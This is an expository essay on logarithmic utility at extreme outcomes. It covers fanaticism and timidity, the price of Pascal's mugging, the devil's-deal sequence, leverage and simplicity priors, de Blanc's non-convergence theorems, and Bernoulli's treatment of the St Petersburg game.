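# Logarithmic decision rules at extreme outcomes: fanaticism about vast gains and infinite aversion to zero

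## What is a logarithmic decision rule?

A logarithmic decision rule is a way of choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. The agent takes the logarithm of the size of each possible outcome, averages those logarithms weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. The size may be a sum of money, a number of lives or a measure of how good the outcome is overall. Economists often use the logarithm as a rough model of how much money matters to people who have different amounts of it. Investors and professional gamblers use the same formula, called Kelly betting, to decide how much to stake.

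Most of the rule's appeal comes from moderate gambles. Extreme outcomes are more awkward. The logarithm grows more and more slowly as outcomes get larger, but it has no upper limit, and it falls towards minus infinity as outcomes shrink to zero. This raises the worry that an agent who follows the rule might give up a great deal for a minuscule chance of something vast, and almost anything to avoid a minuscule chance of ending with nothing.

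### From expected value to the logarithm

The simplest way to rank gambles is by expected value. If a gamble yields outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected value is

E[x] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Expected utility theory adds a step. It first converts each outcome into a number u(x), the outcome's utility, and then averages the utilities:

E[u(x)] = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If each extra unit of x adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount of x to a gamble with the same expected amount. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the example of preferring to save 10 lives for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11.

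The logarithmic rule assigns wealth x the utility u(x) = ln x, so an agent maximises E[ln x]. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738, partly in answer to the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout. Ben Lynn's *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility* (undated) retraces the derivation. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain dx adds utility dy in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the person's existing wealth x. This gives dy = k dx/x, which integrates to y = k ln x + c. The constants k and c only set the unit and starting point of the scale, so they don't affect how gambles compare.

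Lynn adapts an argument of Bernoulli's about currencies to support the claim that the benefit of a given sum is inversely proportional to the recipient's wealth. Suppose Alice has a million Australian dollars and Bob has a million pounds, and one dollar does as much for Alice as one pound does for Bob. If a pound is worth two dollars, then a pound does twice as much for Alice as for Bob, who is twice as rich. But the assumption that a dollar does as much for Alice as a pound does for Bob already contains most of the conclusion. Someone who doubts that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally at every level of wealth will not grant it.

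The same rule has a second form that is often easier to work with. The geometric mean of a gamble is the product of its outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability:

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ln G = p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + … = E[ln x]. Because the logarithm always increases with its argument, G and E[ln x] rank gambles identically. G has the practical advantage of being in the same units as the outcomes, such as ducats or lives.

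Suppose an agent with 100 units of money can stake 50 of them on a fair coin, ending with either 50 or 150. The expected value is 100, the same as declining. But the average logarithm is (ln 50 + ln 150)/2 ≈ 4.461, which is less than ln 100 ≈ 4.605, so the agent declines. The agent values the gamble the same as having the geometric mean of the two outcomes for certain, which is √(50 × 150) ≈ 86.6 units. Having to take the bet is therefore as bad as losing about 13 units.

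For the bet to be acceptable, the winning outcome has to rise to 200, since √(50 × 200) = 100. At even odds, a doubling offsets a halving, and a tenfold gain offsets a fall to a tenth. The rule depends on ratios, each raised to the power of its probability. If the chance of a halving rises to three in four, the other outcome has to be an eightfold gain to offset it.

Because the rule depends on ratios, what an agent owns outside the gamble affects its choices. The 50-unit bet is as bad for our agent as losing 13 units for certain, but for an agent who starts with 1,000 units it is only as bad as losing about 1.25. Bernoulli illustrated this with a merchant, Caius, who had 10,000 roubles' worth of goods at sea, a 5% chance of losing them, and an offer of insurance for 800 roubles. The expected loss is 500 roubles, so a merchant who maximised expected value would never buy the insurance. Under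 the logarithmic rule, by Lynn's working, Caius should buy it only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 roubles. That other wealth is his *baseline* (written b below), which is what an agent has if a gamble yields nothing.

### The logarithm among its neighbours

The logarithm belongs to a family of utility functions that economists use when they want an agent's attitude to proportional risks to be the same at every level of wealth. They measure that attitude by the quantity −x·u″(x)/u′(x), relative risk aversion. Holding it constant at some number γ gives the family with *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA):

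u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

At γ = 0 the formula equals x, so the agent maximises expected value. At γ = 1 it is undefined because it divides by zero. But subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) doesn't change how the agent ranks options for any other γ, and the result, (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), tends to ln x as γ approaches 1, so ln x is used for the γ = 1 case.

| Risk aversion | Example | As x falls to 0 | As x grows | Sure amount as good as an even chance of 50 or 150 |
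|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | 2√x (γ = ½) | utility stops at 0: bounded below | no highest value: unbounded above | 93.3 |
| γ = 1 | ln x | no lowest value: unbounded below | no highest value: unbounded above | 86.6 |
| γ above 1 | −1/x (γ = 2) | no lowest value: unbounded below | utility never reaches 0: bounded above | 75 |

The three examples differ only in degree on the everyday gamble, but at higher stakes they disagree about which losses a large enough gain can make up for. An agent with 100 units and the square-root function will accept an even chance of losing everything if the other outcome brings 400. An agent with −1/x will refuse a 50% chance of halving those 100 units, whatever the prize, because the halving lowers utility by 0.01 and no finite fortune raises it by as much. The logarithmic agent falls between them. A large enough gain can make up for a given chance of any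 loss short of total loss, but no gain can make up for a chance of total loss.

The logarithm is the only utility function in this family that is unbounded at both ends, but this isn't true of risk-averse utility functions in general. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a utility function that flattens as payoffs grow need not have an upper bound; it has one only if the contribution of each extra unit falls fast enough. For the logarithm, that contribution falls too slowly to create an upper bound.

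### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines *fanaticism* as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a gamble giving V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than v for certain. The motivating case is a donor with $2,000 who can either pay for bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative physics with a minuscule chance of letting blissful life continue indefinitely. A fanatic funds the physics if the possible payoff is big enough, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

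Wilkinson traces this use of "fanaticism" to a 2011 article on infinite ethics by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to the dissertation of Beckstead (2013). But Beckstead used the word only for preferring any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any chance of a finitely good one. Beckstead called the finite version *recklessness*, and Beckstead and Thomas keep that usage. This report uses "fanaticism" in Wilkinson's finite sense because the cases that matter for a logarithmic rule are mostly finite.

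One difference between the definitions matters. Beckstead and Thomas state theirs in terms of payoffs, which are gains over a fixed baseline. An agent with baseline b who wins a payoff y ends up with x = b + y. So a gamble that gives "0 otherwise" leaves a losing agent with x = b, not with a *zero outcome*, x = 0, in which the agent has nothing left. Confusing the two is harmless for most decision rules, but it completely changes the logarithmic rule's verdict, because any chance of x = 0 makes the average logarithm minus infinity.

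The opposite failing, *timidity*, is letting a slight drop in the probability of a payoff outweigh any increase in its size. A timid agent might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept timidity or reject transitivity, the principle that an option which is better than a second one is also better than anything the second one beats.

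Fanaticism can also apply to losses. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) includes this in its definition, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a more extreme disaster is worse. The logarithmic rule's aversion to zero is stronger, because x = 0 is one fixed outcome that outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, whereas Russell's disaster can become more extreme as its probability shrinks.

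*Pascal's mugging* illustrates fanaticism with a swindle in which someone demands a small payment in return for a vast but finite reward that will almost certainly not come. The name comes from Yudkowsky (2007), where the mugger makes a threat instead of a promise. A stranger says they will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. (The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high.) Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that assigns probabilities to hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that describes them. A very short program can describe a very large number, so the stakes in a story can grow far faster than its probability shrinks.

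Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger meets Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected utility and values two happy days exactly twice as much as one. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain nearly 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. The mugger points out that the offer involves no infinite values, so the usual doubts about infinity in Pascal's wager do not apply. Pascal also says that he does not believe in risk aversion, and the dialogue does not settle how an agent who averages logarithms should respond.

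### The logarithm of what?

The formula E[ln x] does not settle what x measures, and people who defend the rule have had two quite different things in mind.

On what might be called the resource reading, x is an amount of something useful, such as money, and ln x is how much good that amount does. The agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. The logarithm only reflects the fact that a thousand pounds matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

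On the value reading, x is the goodness of the outcome, with any diminishing returns already taken into account, so an outcome with x = 200 is twice as good as one with x = 100. The agent still ranks gambles by the geometric mean of goodness rather than the arithmetic mean. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of caution "pure" risk aversion because it is aversion to risk in value, not just in the size of payoffs.

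Two planners might both rank possible futures by the expected logarithm of the number of good lives. One holds the resource reading, and thinks that going from one billion lives to two adds as much goodness as going from four billion to eight. The other holds the value reading, and thinks the second change adds four times as much goodness, but gives both changes equal weight when comparing gambles. They agree about every gamble over numbers of lives, but for different reasons, so they are open to different criticisms. An argument that every good life adds the same value, however many there are already, would refute the first planner's view but not the second's.

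Many decision theorists would say that the value reading rests on a misuse of the word "utility". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if maximising the ordinary expectation of some function of outcomes. These theorists use "utility" to mean that function. On their view, someone who claims to maximise the geometric mean of utility has picked the wrong function, and their real utility is the logarithm of what they call utility. Nor can the scores given to outcomes be chosen separately from the method of averaging them. If you were writing down goodness scores for a robot that would act on your behalf, you would first need to know how the robot averages them, because the same scores would produce different behaviour under the two methods.

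The reply is that we can decide how good outcomes are before choosing how to average them. Moral philosophers argue about whether one future is much better than another without mentioning gambles. Two people could agree that three outcomes have goodness 50, 110 and 200, and still disagree about whether to swap the middle one for an even chance of the other two. The gamble's arithmetic mean is 125, which is above 110 and favours the swap, while its geometric mean is 100, which is below 110 and counts against it. Their disagreement seems to be about how to evaluate the gamble, not about how good the outcomes are.

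Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether there are facts about *how much* better one outcome is than another, independent of anyone's choices under risk. Beckstead and Thomas note that some philosophers accept such facts, while others, including John Broome, regard the question "how much better?" as at best ambiguous and treat expected value theory as a way of giving it a meaning. On Broome's view, the value reading has no independent content.

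The objectors are right about choices. As long as every outcome is above zero, no pattern of behaviour could distinguish a geometric averager of goodness from an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of goodness. A defender might point to agents who want to avoid some outcome no matter what. Geometric averaging describes them neatly by giving that outcome a value of zero, which no assignment of finite utilities can match. But this gives the value reading no special advantage, since an agent who takes the logarithm of money also reaches minus infinity at bankruptcy.

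The value reading also has a problem that the resource reading mostly avoids, because a bank balance has an obvious zero while goodness may not. Wilkinson notes that numerical scales of value are normally unique only up to a choice of unit and starting point. Changing the starting point never changes how ordinary averaging ranks options, but it can change how geometric averaging ranks them. If we add 1,000 to each of the three scores above, the sure outcome becomes 1,110 and the geometric mean of the gamble becomes about 1,122. The agent who refused the swap now accepts it, even though only the starting point of the scale has changed.

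## Does slow growth protect the rule from tiny chances of vast gains?

A mugging for cash is a clean test of the logarithm because a bank balance has an obvious zero. As long as the agent would have something left after losing, some finite promise is always big enough to persuade it to hand over the money, although the logarithm's slow growth makes the required promise enormously larger. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a forum post, dismisses Pascal's mugging on the ground that its author's utility grows less than proportionally with the number of humans, so the mugger's enormous number is of no interest. The logarithm also grows less than proportionally, so that property alone is not enough protection.

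### The price of a mugging

Suppose an agent has wealth w and a stranger asks for a payment c. The agent thinks that with probability p the stranger will keep a promise to bring their total wealth up to W, and that otherwise the money is gone. Refusing is worth ln w. Paying is worth p ln W + (1 − p) ln(w − c). So the agent pays if

p ln W + (1 − p) ln(w − c) > ln w

Solving for W gives the price of the mugging:

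W > w × (w/(w − c))^((1−p)/p)

The base, w/(w − c), is the growth factor that would undo the loss. The exponent is the odds against the stranger keeping the promise. If the payment is 1% of wealth and the odds are 999 to 1 against, the prize has to make up for 999 compounded losses of 1%, which takes a growth factor of 1.0101^999, or about 23,000. The table shows how large the winning total must be, as a multiple of present wealth, for various agents to pay 1%.

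| Probability of the prize | Expected value (x) | Square root (√x) | Logarithm (ln x) | Bounded above (−1/x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | no prize is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 36 | 23,000 | no prize is enough |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 25 million | 10^4365 | no prize is enough |

When the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the logarithmic agent is only a little more demanding than someone who maximises expected value, but the logarithmic agent requires a prize with more than 4,000 digits when the chance falls to one in a million.

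The change happens around the point where the fraction of wealth at stake, c/w, equals the probability p. When the payment is a small part of the agent's wealth, the required total is roughly w × e^(c/(wp)). If c/w is much smaller than p, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the agent asks for a gain of about c/p, just as an expected-value maximiser would. As c/w rises above p, the required gain quickly becomes far larger than c/p.

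Suppose a stranger asks someone with $50,000 for five dollars, one ten-thousandth of their wealth, and promises a larger sum in return. If the person follows the logarithmic rule and gives the stranger a one in 1,000 chance of paying, they will want a gain of about $5,250, only slightly more than the $5,000 or so an expected-value maximiser would want. If they think the chance is one in a million, they will want 2.7 × 10^43 times their present wealth.

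Slow growth gives the least protection to agents who start with a lot. Consider a planner who ranks prospects by the expected logarithm of the number of people alive, currently about eight billion. The planner can sacrifice 1,000 of them for a one in a million chance of creating many more. An expected-value maximiser would agree if success added a billion lives, and the logarithmic planner would agree at 1.07 billion. Their thresholds differ greatly only at much longer odds. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected-value maximiser requires a trillion extra lives and the logarithmic planner requires about 10^64.

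The same formula applies to Pascal in Bostrom's dialogue if he follows a logarithmic rule. Suppose he expects 10,000 more happy days and values his wallet at one of them. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he should hand over the wallet only if the prize would multiply his happy days by a number with at least about 434 billion digits. The mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days would multiply them by only about 10^14, so Pascal keeps the wallet.

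But the mugger can easily promise more. 10^(10^12) happy days would be enough, and that number takes only a few symbols to write. The arrow notation Yudkowsky uses makes large promises even easier to write. He points out that multiplying 3^^^^3 by a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible and a 1 leaves pretty much 3^^^^3. Taking a logarithm doesn't protect the agent, because the logarithm of a tower of threes is about 1.1 times a tower one level shorter. If the probability has several million zeros after the decimal point, a promise to multiply the agent's wealth by a tower of five threes is more than enough to extract 1% of it, and that tower is far smaller than 3^^^3, let alone 3^^^^3.

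### Fanatical with a baseline, timid without one

These examples suggest that the logarithmic rule is fanatical, and the proof is short. Let the agent have a baseline b above zero. They can have a payoff v for certain, for a total of b + v, or a payoff V with probability p. Since ln(b + V) = ln b + ln(1 + V/b), the gamble is better if

p ln(1 + V/b) > ln(1 + v/b)

which rearranges to

V > b × ((1 + v/b)^(1/p) − 1)

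The right-hand side is finite for any positive b, any v and any p above zero. So some finite payoff always makes the gamble better than the sure thing, which is the definition of fanaticism.

The prize may have to be very large. With a baseline of 100 units, a one in 1,000 chance beats a sure gain of one unit only if the prize is above 2.1 million units, and it beats a sure gain of 100 units only if the prize is above 10^303. But the definition of fanaticism requires only that a large enough prize exist.

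The argument in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* therefore needs a stronger premise. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, an expected utility maximiser escapes fanaticism only if the utility of finite payoffs has an upper limit, but logarithmic utility grows without limit.

Adding a second layer of caution doesn't help either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious agent shrinks the probability of the better outcomes before averaging. Beckstead and Thomas observe that this theory is still fanatical if utility is unbounded. For a logarithmic agent, the shrunken probability replaces p in the price formula. If the agent squares probabilities, a one in 1,000 chance counts as one in a million, and the payoff needed to persuade them to give up 1% of their wealth rises from 23,000 times that wealth to 10^4365 times, which is still finite.

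Slow growth doesn't protect the rule on the value reading either, where x is goodness and the logarithm expresses caution about risk. Russell distinguishes two ways to reject fanaticism. One is to hold that goodness is bounded. The other is to allow unlimited goodness but evaluate gambles by something other than their expected goodness, such as the expectation of a separate, bounded utility function. A geometric averager of goodness does replace expected goodness, but with the expected logarithm of goodness, and the logarithm is also unbounded.

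If b is zero, however, losing the gamble leaves the agent with x = 0, and any chance of that outweighs any finite prize. (A later section discusses why zero should count for so much.) The agent prefers one unit for certain to a 99.9% chance of a trillion, or even of 3^^^^3. They never gamble on a tiny chance of a vast gain, so they are not fanatical.

Agents with no baseline are instead extremely timid. By Beckstead and Thomas's definition, a timid agent lets a slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the prize, however strictly we interpret "slight". Agents with no baseline meet this definition because even a drop from certainty to 99.9999999% outweighs any increase in the prize for them.

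Small positive baselines lie between these cases in one respect. For a fixed sure payoff and a fixed probability, the prize that the agent demands rises without limit as b shrinks towards zero. An agent with b = 0.01, for example, would give up one sure unit for an even chance of a prize only if the prize were worth more than 102 units, and for a one in 1,000 chance only if it were worth more than 10^2002. Such an agent is fanatical by the definition but would turn down any ordinary long shot.

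### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas show that a decision rule must be fanatical, timid or intransitive, so the logarithmic rule, which is transitive, can avoid fanaticism only by being timid. They introduce the result with a story. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and only slightly lowers the probability that the ticket works, multiplying it by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but its probability of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

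The general proof has the same structure. It starts with any payoff for certain. If we are not timid, we can always lower the probability slightly and raise the payoff enough to make the new gamble better. Repeating this takes the probability from certainty down to any positive number in a finite number of steps. Transitivity then implies that the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, which is fanaticism. The steps need not get stuck approaching some threshold probability, because the definition of timidity covers drops at every starting probability. Someone who is not timid can therefore take one slight step onto the threshold and another past it.

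An agent who ranks gambles by a single finite number, such as E[ln x], has transitive preferences because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. With a positive baseline, the logarithmic agent also isn't timid, and the proof shows that an agent with both properties is fanatical.

Such an agent still turns the devil down. Suppose they are certain to live one more year, so b = 1, and the ticket adds years to that. After n swaps, the expected logarithm of their total remaining life is 0.999^n × ln(1 + 10^n), or very nearly 0.999^n × n × ln 10. The last column of the table converts this into the guaranteed years of life that the agent would find equally good.

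| Swaps | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Equally good sure total, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 11 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% | 3 × 10^90 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% | 5 × 10^367 |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% | 4 × 10^33 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | 1.0 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the best place to stop is at about the thousandth swap. Each swap adds ln 10 to the logarithm of the prize. That doubles the logarithm when the prize is ten years but increases it by only 1% when the prize is 10^100 years. Around the thousandth swap the increase is only 0.1%, and the 0.1% fall in probability cancels it out. An expected-value maximiser would take all 50,000 swaps.

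Stopping after 1,000 swaps looks sensible compared with near-certain death, but the agent has still traded a sure extra year for a gamble with a 63% chance of no extra time, and stopped only because of the prizes the devil chose. Suppose the devil instead raises the *logarithm* of the total lifespan by 1% at each swap, starting from ten years. The first offer is only about 10.2 years. But each swap now multiplies the expected logarithm by 1.01 × 0.999, which is more than 1, so the agent never has a reason to stop. After 50,000 swaps the prize is about 10^(10^216) years, and the chance of getting it is again less than 1 in 10^21.

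With no baseline, the agent refuses the first swap because it carries a 0.1% chance of zero. But an agent with even one guaranteed second of life keeps accepting the original swaps until about number 992, and ends up with a 63% chance of dying a second later. Cutting the baseline to a tenth makes them stop only about one swap earlier, since the devil's prizes grow tenfold each time. The baseline would have to shrink to about 10^−999 of a year before they refused the first offer.

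### A ceiling on prizes

In practice there may be limits to what anyone can deliver. Suppose the agent is certain that no outcome can exceed M times their present wealth. Then the largest fraction f of their wealth that they would pay for a chance p of the best possible outcome satisfies

p ln M + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) = 0

When p is small, f is about p × ln M. For M = 10^100, ln M is only 230, so at a probability of one in a million the agent would pay at most 0.023% of their wealth. An expected-value maximiser with the same beliefs would pay all of theirs.

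This advantage of slow growth doesn't depend much on where the ceiling is. The known universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Raising the ceiling from 10^80 to 10^100 increases the most that the agent would pay by a quarter, but multiplies the expected value of the prize by 10^20. If we are unsure about the limits of technology, it is reassuring that our decisions aren't very sensitive to the exponent.

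The agent still pays some muggers. An agent with $50,000 would pay up to $11.50 for a one in a million chance of the maximum prize, so they would hand over the five dollars. At one in a billion, they would pay at most about a cent.

The calculation also assumes certainty about the ceiling. If the agent assigns even a tiny probability to physics that allows unlimited growth, or to beings outside a simulated universe, the sum must again include prizes beyond the ceiling. How much those prizes matter depends on how quickly their probability falls as they grow.

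### Can beliefs do the rest?

The mugging formula treats the probability p as fixed while the promise grows, but a sensible person would probably believe larger promises less. An undated forum post, *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends a strong version of this reply, the "dogmatic" view that we should be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post concedes that penalising vast promises would not eliminate recklessness, because some long shots would survive the penalty and new evidence might overcome it.

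An agent's beliefs about muggers can't stop it from being fanatical, because fanaticism concerns what the agent would prefer *given* a probability. But the right beliefs could ensure that the agent never faces a gamble that exploits its fanaticism.

Let π(y) be the agent's credence that a promise to multiply their wealth by y will come true. When π(y) × ln y is small, the agent would pay roughly that fraction of their wealth for the promise.

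If π(y) falls like 1/y, the agent is protected from vast promises. They would pay about 4.5% of their wealth for a promise to multiply it by 100, but only 0.0014% for a promise to multiply it by a million, and even less for larger promises. An expected-value maximiser with the same beliefs is not protected, because the promised gain grows as fast as the credence shrinks.

If π(y) falls more slowly than 1/ln y, a mugger can extract any share of the logarithmic agent's wealth short of all of it by promising a large enough y. For instance, if π(y) is proportional to 1/√(ln y), the product π(y) ln y grows without limit, like √(ln y). At the boundary, where π(y) is proportional to 1/ln y, the product is constant and bigger promises make no difference.

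A logarithmic agent therefore needs much less scepticism to turn down a promise of vast gains. To refuse to give up 1% of their wealth for a promise to multiply it by 10^100, an expected-value maximiser needs a credence below about 1 in 10^102. The logarithmic agent needs one below about 1 in 22,900, and few people would find it hard to justify that much doubt about a stranger in an alley. This applies to a single promise, but expected logarithmic utility can still be infinite when there are infinitely many possible prizes, as in a game that Karl Menger described in 1934.

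The economist Robin Hanson suggested that your credence in being able to affect y people should fall roughly in proportion to 1/y, which is usually called a *leverage penalty*. If a world contains y people, only a few of them can decide the fate of all the rest. So before looking at any evidence about who you are, you should think it unlikely that you are one of those few, and more unlikely the larger y is.

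This gives the logarithmic agent more than enough protection, perhaps too much. If someone offers the planner with eight billion people 10^100 more at a cost of 1,000 lives, the leverage penalty sets the initial credence in the offer at about 10^−100. An expected-value maximiser would accept after seeing evidence that favoured the offer being genuine by 1,000 to 1. The logarithmic planner would need about 6 × 10^90 to 1, equivalent to correctly predicting around 300 coin tosses in a row. For a promise of 10^(10^100) people, no one could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to persuade the planner.

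The penalty might be acceptable for muggers' offers, but it also applies to scientific theories. If a simple and well-tested theory of physics implied that our descendants could number 10^(10^100), and that people now could affect whether they exist, an agent with this penalty would have to reject the theory (or at least that implication) no matter what astronomers observed. The penalty is also less natural for prizes that don't involve other people, such as the happy days Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal. To cover that case, we'd have to count moments of life instead of people, and treat a moment that determines a vast number of later ones as equally improbable.

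#### Simplicity priors

Another common way to assign initial probabilities is by simplicity. In *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a computer program gets a probability of roughly 2^−n. But a short program can describe a gain so vast that even its logarithm more than offsets this low probability.

The largest number that a program of n bits can print before it halts grows faster than any computable function of n, that is, any function a computer program could calculate. Its logarithm does too, because if some computable function f(n) always stayed above the logarithm, then e^f(n) would be computable and would always stay above the number itself, which is impossible. So the logarithm of the largest prize that n bits can describe grows faster than 2^n, the factor by which the prize's probability shrinks.

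Because credences have to sum to 1, they must be small for most large numbers, but they don't have to fall quickly for all of them. Numbers with short descriptions can be exceptions, and the mugger can choose one of those.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this line of thought into a theorem. An agent faces an unknown environment that takes in one natural number and returns another, and the agent's utility depends on the number returned. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs. They give positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and there is a computable lower bound on those probabilities. De Blanc asks for the expected utility of an input, k, that the agent has not tried.

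The proof constructs a series of hypotheses that are more generous than they are improbable:

1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the programs up to number j returns when given k. B is not computable, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that halts on k, construct an environment that matches all the data so far. On any new input, it searches for the first number whose utility is at least as large as the program's output, and returns that number.
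3. One of the environments constructed from programs up to number j therefore gives a utility of at least B(j). Its probability is at least 1/q(j), where q is a computable function.
4. Since B exceeds q infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum are at least 1 in size. The sum cannot converge.

The theorem applies to any unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate, including the logarithm. Step 2 works even when utility grows slowly. To find a utility of 1,000, the search must continue to e^1000, or about 10^434, whereas with a linear utility function it could stop at 1,000. But the search program is hardly any longer, so the prior makes it only slightly less probable. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

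This is worse than being open to muggings. An agent who pays a mugger can still rank its options, but the agent in the theorem has no expected utilities to compare, even when no mugger is present.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. Here the utility function assigns a value to the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If utility is unbounded above, in a way that a computer could verify, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If it is unbounded below, the expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. If it is unbounded at both ends, only "undefined" is left. A logarithmic agent whose wealth can come as close as we like to zero falls into this last group, while one with a secure baseline has only the trouble at the top.

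De Blanc considers the most questionable assumption to be that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, comparing it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and not about their family. An agent that cares about the world itself might avoid the problem, depending on its utility function. Excluding some computable environments from consideration is another way to avoid it. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility is perhaps the simplest remedy.

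*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a restriction with the same effect for AIXI, an idealised agent of this kind that combines Solomonoff induction with expected utility. The paper requires utility to be continuous so that a best policy exists. Continuity means that the effect of future differences on utility shrinks towards zero as they become more distant. On the paper's space of infinite histories, every continuous real-valued function is bounded, so utility cannot be the logarithm of an unlimited quantity.

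One could instead keep the unbounded utility and compare infinite averages. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) does this with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of different sizes. A chance p of playing the St Petersburg game is then worth p times the game's infinite value. This method can compare gambles that standard expected utility theory can't rank. But it doesn't protect the rule from tiny chances of vast gains, because any positive fraction of an infinite value is still larger than every finite value.

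#### Penalising long computations

Solomonoff induction penalises hypotheses for the length of their programs but not for how long they take to run. Yudkowsky considered penalising running time too, since simulating 3^^^^3 people would take at least that many steps. He called this a hack that solves the problem, but doubted that it was true. Simulating a universe of real galaxies takes far more computation than simulating one in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a backdrop, so a strong enough penalty would favour the hypothesis that they are only lights.

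Slow growth makes this proposal more attractive than it was for Yudkowsky's linear agent. Suppose the prize consists of lives or days that a computation must run through one at a time, so multiplying what the agent has by y takes at least y steps. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by its number of steps, T, keeps the expected value finite. For the expected logarithm, dividing by ln T is enough, because ln y is never more than ln T. Each hypothesis then contributes no more to the expected logarithm than its original probability, and those probabilities sum to at most 1.

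For a universe that takes 10^100 steps to compute, the linear agent needs a penalty of 10^100, while the logarithmic agent needs a penalty of only 230. Ordinary astronomy could provide the roughly eight bits of evidence needed to cancel the smaller penalty. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior because running times can grow faster than any computable function, so the penalised probabilities no longer have a computable lower bound. It is still unclear whether long computations are less likely, but a mild bias against them is easier to accept than an overwhelming one.

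Making the utility function grow even more slowly can also fix it. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, yet every policy has a finite expected utility, because a program can produce utility only in proportion to its length. But no unbounded function that a computer could calculate stays below this utility, and the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm and all other such functions grow too fast to keep expected utility finite.

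## Can a gamble have infinite expected log value?

De Blanc's theorem concerns an agent that is deeply unsure what kind of world it faces. A game with known odds can also have infinite expected log value if its prizes grow fast enough.

### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^(n−1) units, so the prize starts at one unit and doubles with each further toss. The probability of that prize is 2^(−n), so each possible prize adds 2^(−n) × 2^(n−1) = ½ to the expected winnings. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected winnings are infinite. An agent who maximises expected value would pay any finite price to play, although the player wins two units or less in three games out of four.

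Nicolas Bernoulli posed the St. Petersburg problem to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. The game is named after the city whose academy published his cousin Daniel Bernoulli's answer, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954). Nicolas had remarked that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

Daniel's answer was to average logarithms. If we count only the prize, the expected logarithm is

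E[ln prize] = Σ 2^(−n) × (n − 1) ln 2 = ln 2 × (0 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) = ln 2

because the series in brackets adds up to 1. A player who owned nothing else would therefore value the game exactly as much as two ducats for certain. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* starts the prizes at two units instead of one, which doubles the answer to four.)

Players who already have money value the game more, but not by much. Bernoulli estimated that it is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, four to someone who owns a hundred and six to someone who owns a thousand. For large fortunes, each doubling of wealth raises the game's value by only about half a ducat, so a player would need roughly 290 billion ducats to value it at twenty.

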